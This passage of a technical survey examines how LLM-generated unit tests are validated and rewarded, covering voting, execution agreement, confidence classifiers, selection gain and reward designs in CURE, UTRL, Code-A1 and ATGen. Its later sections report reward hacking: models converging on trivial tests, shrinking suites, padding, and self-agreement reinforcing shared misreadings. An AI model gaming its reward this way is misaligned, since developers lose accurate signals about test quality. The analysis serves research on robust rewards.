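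*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two sources of error. A small sample of votes may miss the model's most common answer, which more votes fix. The most common answer may also be wrong, in which case more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. The share of votes for the winner helps an evaluator judge the first risk but not the second, because a large majority for a wrong answer looks just as reliable as one for a right answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

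### Voting and execution together

*Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh et al., 2026) presents ConVerTest, a system that combines both kinds of agreement. A model first writes test stubs, which contain an input and a function call but no expected result. It then completes each stub several times, and the system keeps the most frequent completion. Separately, the model writes candidate programs and revises them after answering questions about their possible flaws. The system groups the programs as CodeT does, takes one from the best group, and keeps only the tests that this program passes.

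Taherkhani and colleagues then ran the tests on reference solutions, which ConVerTest itself never uses. The benchmarks were BigCodeBench-Hard, whose tasks call many libraries, and LBPP, a set of 161 handwritten Python problems. The last column in the table below is calculated from the others.

| Benchmark and model | Valid, one completion | Valid, after voting | Valid, after execution agreement | Valid tests kept | Invalid tests kept |
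|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Gemma | 45% | 51% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Qwen3-Coder | 70% | 76% | 91% | 91% | 29% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, GPT-5 mini | 68% | 72% | 86% | 95% | 40% |
| LBPP, Gemma | 45% | 53% | 84% | 89% | 19% |
| LBPP, Qwen3-Coder | 60% | 73% | 88% | 93% | 34% |
| LBPP, GPT-5 mini | 74% | 77% | 84% | 96% | 61% |

Voting adds 3 to 13 points and execution agreement another 7 to 39. Execution probably helps more because it finds the answer in a different way. A model can make arithmetic mistakes when it works out an output without running code, while a program computes the output exactly. But if the model misreads the task, its program and its tests can contain the same misreading.

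The last column suggests that this matters more for better models. GPT-5 mini wrote the fewest invalid tests on LBPP, but about three in five of them passed the filter, compared with one in five of Gemma's. This may be because weaker models make more crude mistakes, which any sensible program exposes, while a stronger model's errors are more often misreadings of the problem that also appear in its programs. If so, a filter based on agreement will miss a growing share of wrong tests as the test generator improves.

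Misreadings are common. In a sample of 100 invalid tests, Taherkhani and colleagues found that 28 expected behaviour the task didn't ask for, 15 misunderstood its logic and 12 misread an edge case. Another 19 used a library or function wrongly, which running the tests should catch more easily.

### Predicting validity from confidence or from the text

*Toward Automated Validation of Language Model Synthesized Test Cases using Semantic Entropy* (Taherkhani, Shin and colleagues, 2024) describes VALTEST, an earlier system that uses the model's uncertainty instead of repeated answers. A language model writes text in small units called tokens and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. At each position, VALTEST takes the five most likely tokens and computes the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is near zero when one token dominates. In one example, the expected output had an entropy of 0.1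 and 0 in two correct tests, and 1.3 and 2 in two incorrect ones.

VALTEST summarises these values by their mean, maximum, minimum, sum and variance, separately for the input and the expected output. A classifier uses the ten resulting numbers to predict whether the test is valid. It needs no reference solution to make this prediction, but it is trained on tests that researchers labelled by running reference solutions.

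Across four benchmarks and four models, confidence filtering raised the share of valid tests by 8 to 29 points but kept between 31% and 88% of the valid tests. For GPT-4o's tests on LeetCode problems, validity rose from 75% to 94% and the mutation score fell by only one point. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HumanEval, validity rose from 63% to 77%, but the filter discarded about two thirds of the valid tests and the mutation score fell from 80% to 63%. Models tend to be more confident about easy inputs, so the filter can favor tests that use them.

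The classifier worked about as well on a new benchmark as on the one it was trained on, as long as the same model wrote the tests. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so this result is weaker evidence that the classifier will keep working during training. If training makes the test generator more confident about both right and wrong outputs, a classifier fitted to an early checkpoint will accept more wrong tests from later ones.

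RM-RF (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) is a 7-billion-parameter model that evaluates a new test without running any code. It reads the source code, the existing tests and the new test, then predicts whether the test suite will run successfully with the new test and whether the new test will increase code coverage and the mutation score. Its training labels came from running tests on Java, Python and Go projects, so "successfully" means only that the test passes on the current code.

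RM-RF's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.69 on validation data, up from 0.59 before training. On a separate set of newer code, its F1 for predicting whether tests run successfully was only 0.55 to 0.57. Its averages can look better than its individual predictions. RM-RF predicted that 33% of GPT-5's tests would be useful, meaning that they would run and increase coverage or the mutation score, and execution showed that 36% were. But it predicted 41% for Go, where the true figure was 67%, and 27% for Java, where it was 7%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, even the overall prediction was far off, at 27% when the true figure was 8%.

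The advantage is speed, since a larger version with 22 billion parameters judged all the samples in under three hours, while building and running the projects took days. Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues haven't yet tried the model as a reward in reinforcement learning, where errors of nearly 20 points could hide most of the changes an evaluator wants to see.

### Properties that hold across inputs

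Sometimes an evaluator doesn't know the right output for an input but knows how the outputs for two inputs should be related. Software testers call this a *metamorphic relation*. In the frequency task, appending an exact copy of the list should double the answer, and so should appending a copy in which new values replace the old ones.

| Program returns | 1 2 2 | 1 2 2 1 2 2 | 1 2 2 11 12 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
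| The right answer | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| The highest frequency | 2 | 4 | **2** |
| The number of distinct values | 2 | **2** | 4 |
| The number of elements whose value repeats | 2 | **6** | 4 |

All four programs return 2 for the first list, so a vote on that input would be unanimous. Checking the two relations exposes all three wrong programs (violations are in bold) without a known correct answer. Such checks can also allow more than one correct output. For example, a property test for sorting can require that the output is in order and contains the same records as the input, without fixing the order of ties.

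An incorrect program can satisfy a relation, as one that always returns zero does for both checks above. The relation can also be wrong for some inputs, so Liang and colleagues treat writing a relation and establishing where it applies as separate tasks. For example, if the second copy of 1 2 2 replaces each value with the next number up, the combined list is 1 2 2 2 3 3 and the right answer is 3, because the value 2 now appears in both halves. A model that misreads the task as being about the highest frequency may also propose a relation that fits that misreading, such as that adding a copy with new values leaves the answer unchanged.

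### Inputs without expected outputs

*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) avoids wrong assertions by having its model write test inputs without assertions. The model writes sixteen programs and sixteen test inputs for each problem. For each generated input, the system records only whether each program finishes normally or fails, for example by crashing. An input counts as good if some programs fail on it and others finish, and as bad if all of them finish. The system discards inputs on which every program fails, since these are probably illegal. It then trains the model to write more good inputs.

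ACE's abstract describes the supervision as coming solely from execution outcomes, but some of these outcomes come from running reference tests. To enter the training data, a program must pass at least 80% of the reference tests and finish normally on at least 30% of the generated inputs. The ranking of the remaining programs gives reference tests a weight of 0.6 and generated inputs a weight of 0.4.

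After five rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on CodeContests rose from 41.7% to 46.7%. In a separate comparison, the full system scored 34.8% on CodeContests and a version with untrained, random inputs scored 30.7%. The paper doesn't explain why the full system scored so much lower in this comparison. Learned inputs seem to help, but none of the variants removed the reference tests, so it's unclear how much a model could learn from crashes alone.

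A record of crashes doesn't show whether a program's answers are wrong. All three wrong programs for the frequency task finish normally on every ordinary list. On an empty list, the record can even favour a wrong program. The correct function shown earlier crashes because `max` needs at least one value, while a program that counts distinct values returns 0. ACE's prompt suggests empty inputs as edge cases, so this input could count as a good one unless the task rules it out. The reference tests would still reject the wrong program, but the generated inputs wouldn't. Huang, Yu and Wei also warn that a model could learn to wrap its code in error handlers, which prevent crashes without fixing the underlying mistakes.

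Assertion accuracy is undefined for these inputs. The number of crashes they cause is as ambiguous as UTRL's score, because both depend on the current programs.

### How much agreement proves

When a program and a test make errors independently, their agreement is strong evidence that both are right. Suppose a program returns the right output for 70% of inputs, 70% of tests expect the right output, and the two match 10% of the time when both are wrong. They then agree on about 50% of inputs, and both are right in about 98% of those cases.

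Now suppose the program and the tests contain the same misreading on 20% of tasks. On the other tasks, each is right 87.5% of the time, so each is still right 70% of the time overall. The remaining errors are independent, as before.

| | Independent errors | Same misreading on 20% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Program is right | 70% | 70% |
| Test is right | 70% | 70% |
| Program and test agree | 50% | 81% |
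| Both are right when they agree | 98% | 75% |

Agreement is 31 points higher in the second column, although neither the program nor the tests are more accurate. If the columns came from an early and a late checkpoint, the logged pass rates would look like steady progress.

Independence also depends on the kind of error. Sampling many answers from one model averages out its random errors, and running code removes arithmetic mistakes, but neither removes a misreading that the model makes every time. Using a different model to write the tests may help. CodeT's accuracy with CodeGen's programs on HumanEval rose from 36.7% to 47.7% when code-davinci-002 wrote the tests instead of CodeGen. But code-davinci-002 also writes much more accurate tests than CodeGen, so this doesn't show how much of the gain came from independence.

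### Training on agreement

If a system rewards programs for passing generated tests, and tests for being passed, reward can rise either because both become correct or because both come to share the same mistake. In case 2 of the first table, a program based on the misreading passes three tests and the correct one passes two. GRPO would therefore reinforce the misreading, and the next batch would probably contain more of it.

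The clearest evidence comes from models that train on maths questions without an answer key. Each response earns a reward if it matches the majority answer to its question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under such a reward, the probability of the model's most common answer tends to one, whether or not that answer is right. It also reports that performance collapsed as this kind of training continued.

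Training on agreement can look successful at first. Suppose the right answer is the most common one on seven questions out of ten, with 60% of the responses. On the other three, the right answer has 30% and one wrong answer has 50%. Average accuracy is 51%. If training raises the most common answer to 100% on every question, accuracy rises to 70%, but the model never gets the other three questions right, where it used to do so 30% of the time. More training of this kind can't bring those right answers back, because the responses no longer include them.

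In practice it can go worse, because what a model learns on one question affects its answers to others. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that a model tends to collapse when it keeps producing its own labels, because the reward favours agreement even on wrong answers. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from AIME 2024, a maths competition, once with majority votes and once with the true answers. The share of responses that gave the majority answer rose much faster in the run that used majority votes.

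Labels that don't change during training can help. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, the original model produced all the majority labels before training began. Training was much more stable than with constantly updated labels, and the results were about as good. The labels still contained the original model's errors, but the model in training could not influence the labels. Other safeguards filter out doubtful votes or intervene when right answers start to disappear, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out.

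These experiments used maths answers. Programs and tests, unlike written answers, can be checked by running code. If the model makes an arithmetic mistake in a test's expected output, a program that computes the output correctly will fail that test. But running the code won't reveal a misreading of the problem that the program and test share, so the risk should be greatest for systems like ZeroCoder that use no reference code or tests.

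### Spot checks against references

A small set of tasks with reference solutions can show whether agreement and accuracy are diverging. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) defines several measures for maths questions that also apply to the expected outputs of tests. *Label accuracy* is the share of questions on which the majority answer is right. *Reward accuracy* is the share of responses that get the same reward from voting as they would from the true answer. A third measure compares the average reward from voting with the average from the true answers.

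Suppose a model predicts the output for the input 5 5 6 6 7 sixteen times and answers 2 ten times, 4 four times and 3 twice. The majority answer is 2, so the voting reward averages 62.5%. The correct answer is 4, so rewarding correct answers instead would give an average of 25%. Only the two responses of 3 receive the correct reward, zero, so reward accuracy is 12.5%. If the gap between the two averages widens from one checkpoint to the next, the model's agreement with itself is growing faster than its accuracy.

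The set of tasks doesn't have to be large. With 200 tasks, one test per task and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 2.8 points, which is small enough to notice a fall of ten points between two checkpoints. The evaluator should also measure accuracy separately for the tests that the agreement check accepts, since those are the ones the system will use. If the check accepts more tests over time and a smaller share of them are right, passing it is weaker evidence that a test is correct than it was at the start.

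## Gains from choosing among several programs

Another way to judge generated tests is to use them to pick a program. In *best-of-N selection*, a developer samples N programs from a model, runs them all on generated tests, and keeps the one that passes the most. Wang and colleagues treat this as a primary measure of CURE's coding performance, with sixteen programs and sixteen tests per task. The *selection gain* is the accuracy of the chosen programs minus the accuracy of programs picked at random.

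Here is the calculation for four tasks with four programs each. The second task is the frequency task, with its wrong, weak and sharp tests. In that task, the correct program ties for first place with the program that returns the highest frequency, so choosing between them at random picks the correct one half the time.

| Task | Correct programs | Random choice | Choice by tests | Gain in points |
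|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 (frequency) | 1 of 4 | 25% | 50% | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 100% | 25 |
| 4 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| **Average** | | **50%** | **62.5%** | **12.5** |

The tests make no difference on tasks 1 and 4, because all the programs for task 1 are correct and all the programs for task 4 are wrong. Perfect tests would select a correct program on tasks 1, 2 and 3, raising accuracy from 50% to 75%, a gain of 25 points. In general, the gain can't exceed the share of tasks with at least one correct program minus the average accuracy.

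Suppose the code generator learns to solve task 3 every time. Random choice then gives 56.25% and choosing by the tests still gives 62.5%, so the gain halves to 6.25 points even though the tests are the same. If the code generator instead writes one correct program for task 4, the gain could rise to 31.25 points, again without any change in the test generator.

One remedy is to look only at tasks where the choice matters. In *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026), a language model picks one of six candidate tests for a reported bug. The paper separately reports accuracy for bugs where only some of the six tests work, which is 64.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 73.8% for GPT-5.2. These figures still depend on how many candidates work, since a random pick succeeds one time in six if one test works and five times in six if five do.

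### The number of programs and tests

Sampling more programs raises the largest possible gain. If each program for a task has an independent 30% chance of being right, at least one of two programs is right 51% of the time, so the gain can't exceed 21 points. With sixteen programs the limit is nearly 70 points, but there are also more wrong programs that might rank first.

Xu and colleagues derive a bound on the chance of choosing a wrong program. Like CVeDRL's accuracy condition, the bound counts every wrong test as a point for the wrong program, so it is very conservative. For tester B from earlier, it requires 316 tests to guarantee a correct choice among sixteen programs 95% of the time, provided at least one is correct.

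### CURE's gains before and after training

CURE's main results table lists the average accuracy of single programs and the accuracy of best-of-16 selection. The selection gains below are the second minus the first, in percentage points. The paper does not report these gains itself.

| Benchmark | 4B before | 4B after | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
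| LiveBench | 5.6 | 7.4 | 4.8 | 14.5 | 15.3 | 12.7 |
| MBPP | 1.7 | 1.6 | 13.1 | 14.4 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| CodeContests | 5.3 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| CodeForces | 9.7 | 9.3 | 3.5 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 13.8 |
| **Average** | **5.6** | **5.9** | **6.3** | **11.3** | **9.4** | **11.7** |

Assertion accuracy rose in all fifteen comparisons, but the selection gain rose in only ten. For the 4B model on LiveCodeBench, accuracy rose from 50.9% to 86.8%, while the gain rose from 5.5 to 5.7 points, a difference of one task in 511. For the 14B model on LiveBench, accuracy rose from 27.8% to 73.3%, but the gain fell from 15.3 to 12.7 points. On CodeForces, the same model's accuracy rose from 20.7% to 82.3%, and its gain rose from 5.2 to 13.8 points.

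The gain on LiveBench shrank partly because the code generator improved too. The 14B model's single programs failed 63.6% of the time before training and 52.5% afterwards. Selection eliminated about 24% of those failures both times, so the smaller gain doesn't mean that the tests got worse. Still, it's striking that this share didn't grow, since the tests were right more than twice as often after training. On CodeForces, the share rose from about 6% to 16%.

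Tests that are often wrong can also be good enough for choosing among programs. If wrong programs pass 30% of right tests and 10% of wrong ones, as with tester B, then sixteen tests that are right 50.9% of the time rank a correct program above a given wrong one about 98% of the time. Raising test accuracy to 86.8% can add only about two percentage points. Most of the remaining failures would come from tasks with no correct program, or from tasks where the programs and tests reflect the same misreading of the task.

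Other explanations are less favorable. The trained model may choose easier inputs, which raises accuracy without making the tests better at catching wrong programs, or its remaining wrong programs may have subtler bugs. CURE's table can't separate these causes, because each comparison changes both the programs and the tests.

Small differences in the table may also be noise. The single-program accuracies are averages over sixteen runs, but Wang and colleagues ran best-of-16 selection only once per benchmark because it takes a lot of computation. The 4B model's improvement in single-program accuracy on LiveCodeBench is 1.4 points according to the paper's appendix, but 0.4 points when calculated from the main table. If the appendix is right, the selection gain on that benchmark fell by 0.8 points instead of rising by 0.2.

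The same calculation gives similarly mixed results for Xu and colleagues' system. The gain rose on TACO, a collection of programming-contest problems, from 4.3 to 11.3 points for their 7B model and from 0.2 to 8.2 points for their 1.5B model. It fell on LiveCodeBench, from 14.5 to 11.8 points for the 7B model and from 7.6 to 6.8 points for the 1.5B model. Single-program accuracy improved in all four cases.

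### Changing one model at a time

Wang and colleagues, who built Code-A1, paired old and new versions of their 3B code generator with old and new versions of the test generator. For each task, the code generator wrote sixteen programs and the test generator wrote sixteen suites without seeing the programs. They then chose the program that passed the most distinct tests. The table gives average accuracy on MBPP+, BigCodeBench and HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests.

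| Code generator | No selection | Old test generator | New test generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60.84% | 65.13% | 65.82% |
| New | 66.15% | 67.45% | 67.81% |

The selection gain falls from 4.29 points with the two old models to 1.66 with the two new ones because of the change in code generator. With the old test generator, switching to the new programs cuts the gain to 1.30 points. The new test generator does slightly better than the old one with both sets of programs, raising the gain from 4.29 to 4.98 points with the old programs and from 1.30 to 1.66 with the new ones. A researcher who compared only the two old models with the two new ones might wrongly conclude that the test generator had got much worse.

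The evidence that the new test generator is better is thin, though. On HumanEval+, which has 164 problems, the new tests raised accuracy by 0.61 points with either code generator, a net gain of one problem. On MBPP+, which has 378 problems, the gain was also one problem with either code generator. On BigCodeBench, it was 1.18 points with the old code generator and 0.18 with the new one. The paper credits the new test generator with "superior discriminatory power", which is a strong conclusion to draw from such small gains. However, the test generator learned to write tests with the program in view, and it couldn't do that in this comparison.

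### UTRL's comparison on fixed programs

Lee and colleagues compared test generators by using each one's tests to choose among programs from the same code generators. For each of 945 TACO tasks, a code generator wrote 32 programs, and they chose the program that passed the most generated tests. A chosen program counted as correct if it passed all the reference tests, an average of 202 per task. The table shows the selection gains in points.

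| Source of the tests | Programs from Qwen3-8B | Programs from Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on reference tests | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with UTRL | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained with UTRL | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| Reference tests | 13.1 | 13.7 |

The paper reports that UTRL's tests produce a gain 3.1 times as large as the untrained model's tests do. This is the average of the table's ratios, 3.8 for the 8B model's programs and 2.3 for the 14B model's. These ratios are unstable because the untrained model's gains are small. The improvements in points, 5.1 and 3.6, are a safer summary and are still large.

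The bottom row gives the highest accuracy that choosing among the programs could reach. The reference tests also decide which programs count as correct, so choosing with them finds a correct program whenever there is one. This gave an accuracy of 21.0% with the 8B model's programs and 24.4% with the 14B model's. On more than three quarters of the tasks, none of the 32 programs was correct, so no test generator could have helped. UTRL's 4B model achieved 53% of the possible gain with the 8B model's programs and 46% with the 14B model's, compared with 14% and 20% before training.

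Lee and colleagues put CURE's 7B model through the same procedure, and its tests gained only 1.7 and 2.0 points. In CURE's own evaluation, the same model gained between 7.9 and 14.5 points when choosing among its own programs. A selection gain therefore means little without the tasks and programs behind it. (UTRL training on the same base model, with a training set of the same size, gave gains of 6.1 and 5.2 points.)

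Comparisons like this also showed that UTRL's second round of training improved its tests, even though the tests rejected a smaller share of programs than before. The second round's tests gave larger gains than the first round's with programs from all four code generators that Lee and colleagues tried.

### Agreement with reference scores

Best-of-N selection uses only the top-ranked program. Lee and colleagues also measured how well generated tests rank all the programs, a measure they call *unit test fidelity*. They collected 128 programs per task, 32 from each of four models, and scored each program twice, by the share of generated tests it passed and by the share of reference tests. They calculated Spearman's correlation between the two sets of scores, which compares only their order. It is 1 if both sets rank the programs identically and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

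The two measures can disagree, as in this made-up example with four programs, of which only the first is correct.

| Program | Reference tests passed | Suite X passed | Suite Y passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | 100% | 20% |
| 3 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| **Correlation with reference** | | **0.8** | **0.2** |

Suite X ranks the programs almost perfectly, but its top-ranked program is wrong, while Suite Y ranks the correct program first even though most of the remaining order is wrong.

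Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on reference tests improved its selection gains but hardly changed its fidelity. UTRL improved both, with a fidelity of 0.741 for the 4B model and 0.764 for the 14B model. Lee and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model did poorly on fidelity because its training examples contained no reasoning, and that this made it harder for the model to write a test suite ranging from basic to difficult cases.

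Fidelity can use tasks where every program is wrong, as long as some are more wrong than others. That matters when more than three quarters of the tasks have no correct program. But it also gives credit for ranking wrong programs against each other, which is of little use to someone who needs a working one.

Average reference scores have the same weakness. When tests from an untrained 14B model were used to choose among the Qwen3-14B programs, the share of reference tests passed rose 8.3 points, compared with 5.7 for tests from the untrained 4B model. But the share of fully correct choices rose only 0.9 points with the 14B model's tests, compared with 2.7 with the 4B model's.

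### Why partly wrong tests can choose well

The main argument for selection gain is that it measures something users want. Someone who samples sixteen programs only needs a correct one to be ranked first, so it doesn't matter if the tests wrongly reject other correct programs.

Suppose a test for the triplet task requires sorted order, and 60% of correct programs pass it but only 10% of wrong ones do. The test is faulty because it rejects 40% of correct programs, but it still gives a point to correct programs six times as often as to wrong ones. *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rates each test by what amounts to Youden's J, and points out that discarding every faulty test loses useful information.

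One method weights tests without a reference solution. It sets one test aside, ranks the programs by the other tests, and checks whether the programs that pass the set-aside test rank higher than those that fail it. If they do, the test gets more weight. This works only if the other tests rank programs better than chance. If most of the tests are based on the same misreading of the problem, the method would favour those tests.

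Sun and colleagues tested the weighting on programs and tests that GPT-3.5-Turbo had written. The better of their two versions chose a correct program for 84.15% of HumanEval problems, 3.66 points more than counting passes did. The advantage was 4.88 points under HumanEval+'s stricter judging. Both gains came from changing only the selection rule, and both are several times the difference that Code-A1's new test generator made. Chen and colleagues also report that a better rule brought relative improvements of up to 50% over the strongest simple rule in their hardest settings.

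*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) distinguishes a hard version of "passes the most tests", which gives a program credit only for suites it passes completely, from a soft version, which gives partial credit. The evaluator also needs a rule for ties. If it counts a tie as a success whenever one of the tied programs is correct, the frequency task in the first table scores 100% instead of 50%, and a useless suite on which every program ties looks perfect.

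### What has to stay the same

The selection gain is comparable across versions of the test generator only if each version's tests are used to choose among the same saved programs for the same tasks. The number of tests, the selection rule, the treatment of ties and the reference tests used to check the chosen program also have to stay the same. Random accuracy and the largest possible gain are then constant, so any change in the gain comes from the generated tests or from sampling noise.

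The noise can be considerable because few tasks affect the result. In UTRL's evaluation with the 8B model's programs, only about 200 of the 945 tasks had a correct program to choose. The standard error of the accuracy is about 0.7 points, so the 0.8-point lead of UTRL's 14B test generator over the 4B one could be chance. Evaluators can reduce the noise by choosing tasks where some of the saved programs are correct and others aren't, and by sampling several sets of tests for each task.

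Even under these conditions, the selection gain can stay nearly the same when the tests get much worse. Suppose a test generator used to write sixteen correct tests per task and now writes eight correct tests and eight with wrong expected outputs that no program returns. Every program fails the eight wrong tests, so they don't affect the ranking. Selecting programs with the eight correct tests may work as well as it did with sixteen, in which case the gain would hardly change. But in a training system that rewards only programs that pass every test, no program would earn any reward.

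## What happens when a quality measure becomes the reward

In reinforcement learning, developers must choose a measure of test quality, or a mixture of several, as the reward. The model then learns to write whatever tests score well on it. A few groups have trained similar test generators with different rewards and recorded how other measures changed.

### Rewarding tests that correct programs pass

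CURE's reward for a generated test depends on how the sorted programs fare on it. If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it. Wang and colleagues derived this rule as an estimate of μ, the average lead that a test gives a correct program over a wrong one. (The formula printed in the paper multiplies over all the programs, wrong ones included, which would rule out any positive reward. The paper's text describes the rule given here.)

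A simpler reward, used for comparison, is 1 if all the correct programs pass the test and 0 otherwise. For example, if six of the sixteen programs for a task are correct and ten are wrong, the reward is 1 whenever all six correct programs pass, regardless of how many of the wrong ones also pass.

| Generated test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Simple reward | CURE's reward |
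|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and sharp | 6 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Right but trivial | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, and no program agrees with it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, and based on a common misreading | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

The simple reward gives a trivial test the maximum score. Trivial tests are also the easiest to get right, so training will tend to produce more of them.

The same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained for 100 steps with the simple reward and, separately, with CURE's. Wrong programs then passed 42.2% of the right tests generated with the simple reward and 36.5% of those generated with CURE's. For wrong tests, the figures were 14.7% and 9.1%. If 80% of the tests are right in both cases, μ is about 0.43 for the simple reward and 0.49 for CURE's. About four fifths of that difference arises because wrong programs pass fewer of the right tests generated with CURE's reward.

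The 80% is an assumption. The simple reward may have produced more accurate tests, since it measures only accuracy, but its tests would have to be right about 88% of the time to match CURE's μ. Wang and colleagues report that CURE's reward did better than every alternative they tried, so the simple reward probably didn't gain that much accuracy. They also found that rewarding only the programs didn't make the model's tests more accurate, even though the same parameters produce both programs and tests.

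CURE's reward also fails to distinguish some tests that differ in quality. In the table, it gives the same score to a trivial test and to a wrong test that no program agrees with, because neither affects which program passes the most tests. That makes sense for choosing among programs, but under the all-or-nothing rule, the wrong test would reject every correct program, while the trivial one would reject none.

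Tasks with no correct program are a bigger problem. A nonsense test that rejects everything gets the highest possible reward on these tasks, because there is no correct program for it to wrongly reject. Unless the training code skips these tasks, the model learns to write bad tests.

### Adding a reward for brevity

CURE's 4-billion-parameter model reasons at length before answering. To shorten this reasoning, Wang and colleagues replaced the reward of each test that scored above its group's average with the median response length of those above-average tests minus the test's own response length. All other tests get the same value as the longest above-average response. A final step rescales the values so that positive and negative ones balance.

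Suppose four tests are above average and their responses are 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 8,000 tokens long. Subtracting each length from the median of 4,000 gives values of 2,000, 1,000, −1,000 and −4,000 before rescaling. Every other test in the group also gets −4,000, so a good test with an 8,000-token response gets the same value as a wrong one. Among above-average tests, the number of wrong programs a test catches no longer affects its value.

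The 4B model, which trained with a length penalty, gave responses that averaged 64.8% of their original length, and its assertion accuracy still rose on all five benchmarks. But its average selection gain barely changed, while that of the 7B and 14B models, which trained without the penalty, rose. The penalty could be the cause, since difficult inputs take longer to work through and penalising length should favour easy ones. However, the 4B model also trained for only 50 steps and started from a much stronger base, so this is only a guess without a comparison run that leaves out the penalty.

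### Weighing validity against difficulty

Wang and colleagues reward Code-A1's test generator for validity and difficulty. Validity is the share of a suite's tests that run, are new and predict the right output. Difficulty is at first the share of the tests that the code generator's program fails, after the system has corrected any wrong predicted outputs. The reward is α times validity plus (1 − α) times difficulty, and they tried several values of α with their 1.5B model.

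With α at 0, the test generator isn't penalized for a wrong prediction, because the system replaces it with the right output. The model's outputs became more random and training was unstable. Its Mul score, the product of accuracy and mutation score, ended at 3.94, only slightly above the untrained model's 3.63 and below the 4.35 of a model with only supervised fine-tuning. With α at 1, the model settled on trivial tests. The code generator's programs passed them, which raised its rewards but gave it little to learn from. With α at 0.5, Mul reached 7.14.

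When α is 0.5, a high score on one part of the reward can still make up for a low score on the other. A suite of five valid tests that the program passes has a validity of 1 and a difficulty of 0, so its reward is 0.5. A suite with two valid tests out of five has a validity of 0.4. If the program fails three of the five tests after correction, the difficulty is 0.6 and the reward is again 0.5, so training would not favor either suite.

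The balance also changes during training. Code-A1 keeps a "Mistake Book", a record of the generated tests that the code generator has failed on each task. Once a task has entries, the difficulty score becomes

(H − N + 1) / 2,

where H is the share of recorded tests that the program passes and N is the share of new tests that it passes. The idea is to reward new tests for being harder than old ones.

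But GRPO only compares suites written for the same task and program, so H is the same for the whole group and cancels out when the optimiser subtracts the group's average. Only the division by two remains, which halves the weight of difficulty and in effect raises α from 1/2 to 2/3.

An ablation is consistent with this calculation. Without the Mistake Book, accuracy was slightly lower (25.50% against 27.05%) and the mutation score slightly higher (27.41% against 26.41%), as expected if difficulty had kept its full weight. Differences this small could also be due to chance.

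Leaving a skill out of the reward altogether can do more damage. In the variant described earlier, where the test generator no longer had to predict outputs, accuracy fell to 11.18%. The mutation score also fell, from 26.41% to 21.72%, and Mul was only 2.43.

### One trivial test

UTRL's reward is 0.85 times the share of sampled programs that the valid tests reject, plus 0.15 times the validity score described earlier. If a suite has fewer than twelve tests, the minimum Lee and colleagues chose, that score is the number of valid tests divided by twelve.

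The minimum can matter even though validity makes up so little of the reward. For example, all eight sampled programs for a task may be so badly wrong that any valid test rejects them.

| Suite | Programs rejected | Valid tests | Reward without the minimum | Reward with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trivial test | 8 of 8 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Twelve varied tests | 8 of 8 | 8 of 12 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

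Both suites reject every program, so validity alone determines which one gets the higher reward. The gap is small, but it can have a large effect when the suites in a group score almost the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

This is probably part of why the exploit appeared in practice. When Lee and colleagues trained a version without the minimum, the model ended up writing very few, trivial tests. In another version with no validity score, more than half of the tests were invalid, compared with less than 35% for the full system. UTRL ignores invalid tests when it counts rejected programs, so without the validity score a wrong test carries no penalty, and an extra test might reject another program.

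Code-A1 keeps the suite from shrinking by requiring exactly five tests, but neither rule prevents padding. A UTRL suite with one useful test and eleven trivial ones still gets the full validity score.

### Moving along a trade-off

The earlier comparison of two ATGen rewards showed that changing the reward mostly shifted the balance between accurate tests and revealing ones. A third version, which combined all the rewards, also left the share of tests that were both accurate and revealing at about 30%. Li and colleagues concluded that adjusting the reward wasn't enough and that the test generator needed harder programs to train on.

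Harder programs involve a similar trade-off. When Li and colleagues raised ATGen's limit from 10 to 30 attempts to find a wrong program that escapes the generated test, the share of bug-revealing inputs rose from 48.0% to 49.9%, but the share of correct outputs fell from 74.1% to 70.7%. Multiplying the two shares gives a rough estimate of how many tests have both a bug-revealing input and a correct output, and this barely changes, from 35.6% to 35.3%.

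ATGen's reward also scores one test at a time, so it doesn't reward variety. When Li and colleagues used the trained model to choose among programs, more than about ten tests per task brought no further improvement. They attribute this to the reward, which trains the model to find a single revealing test.

### Ways to score well without better tests

A test generator can raise its score on each measure covered so far without writing better tests. Some ways of doing this have appeared in experiments, while others follow from how the measure works.

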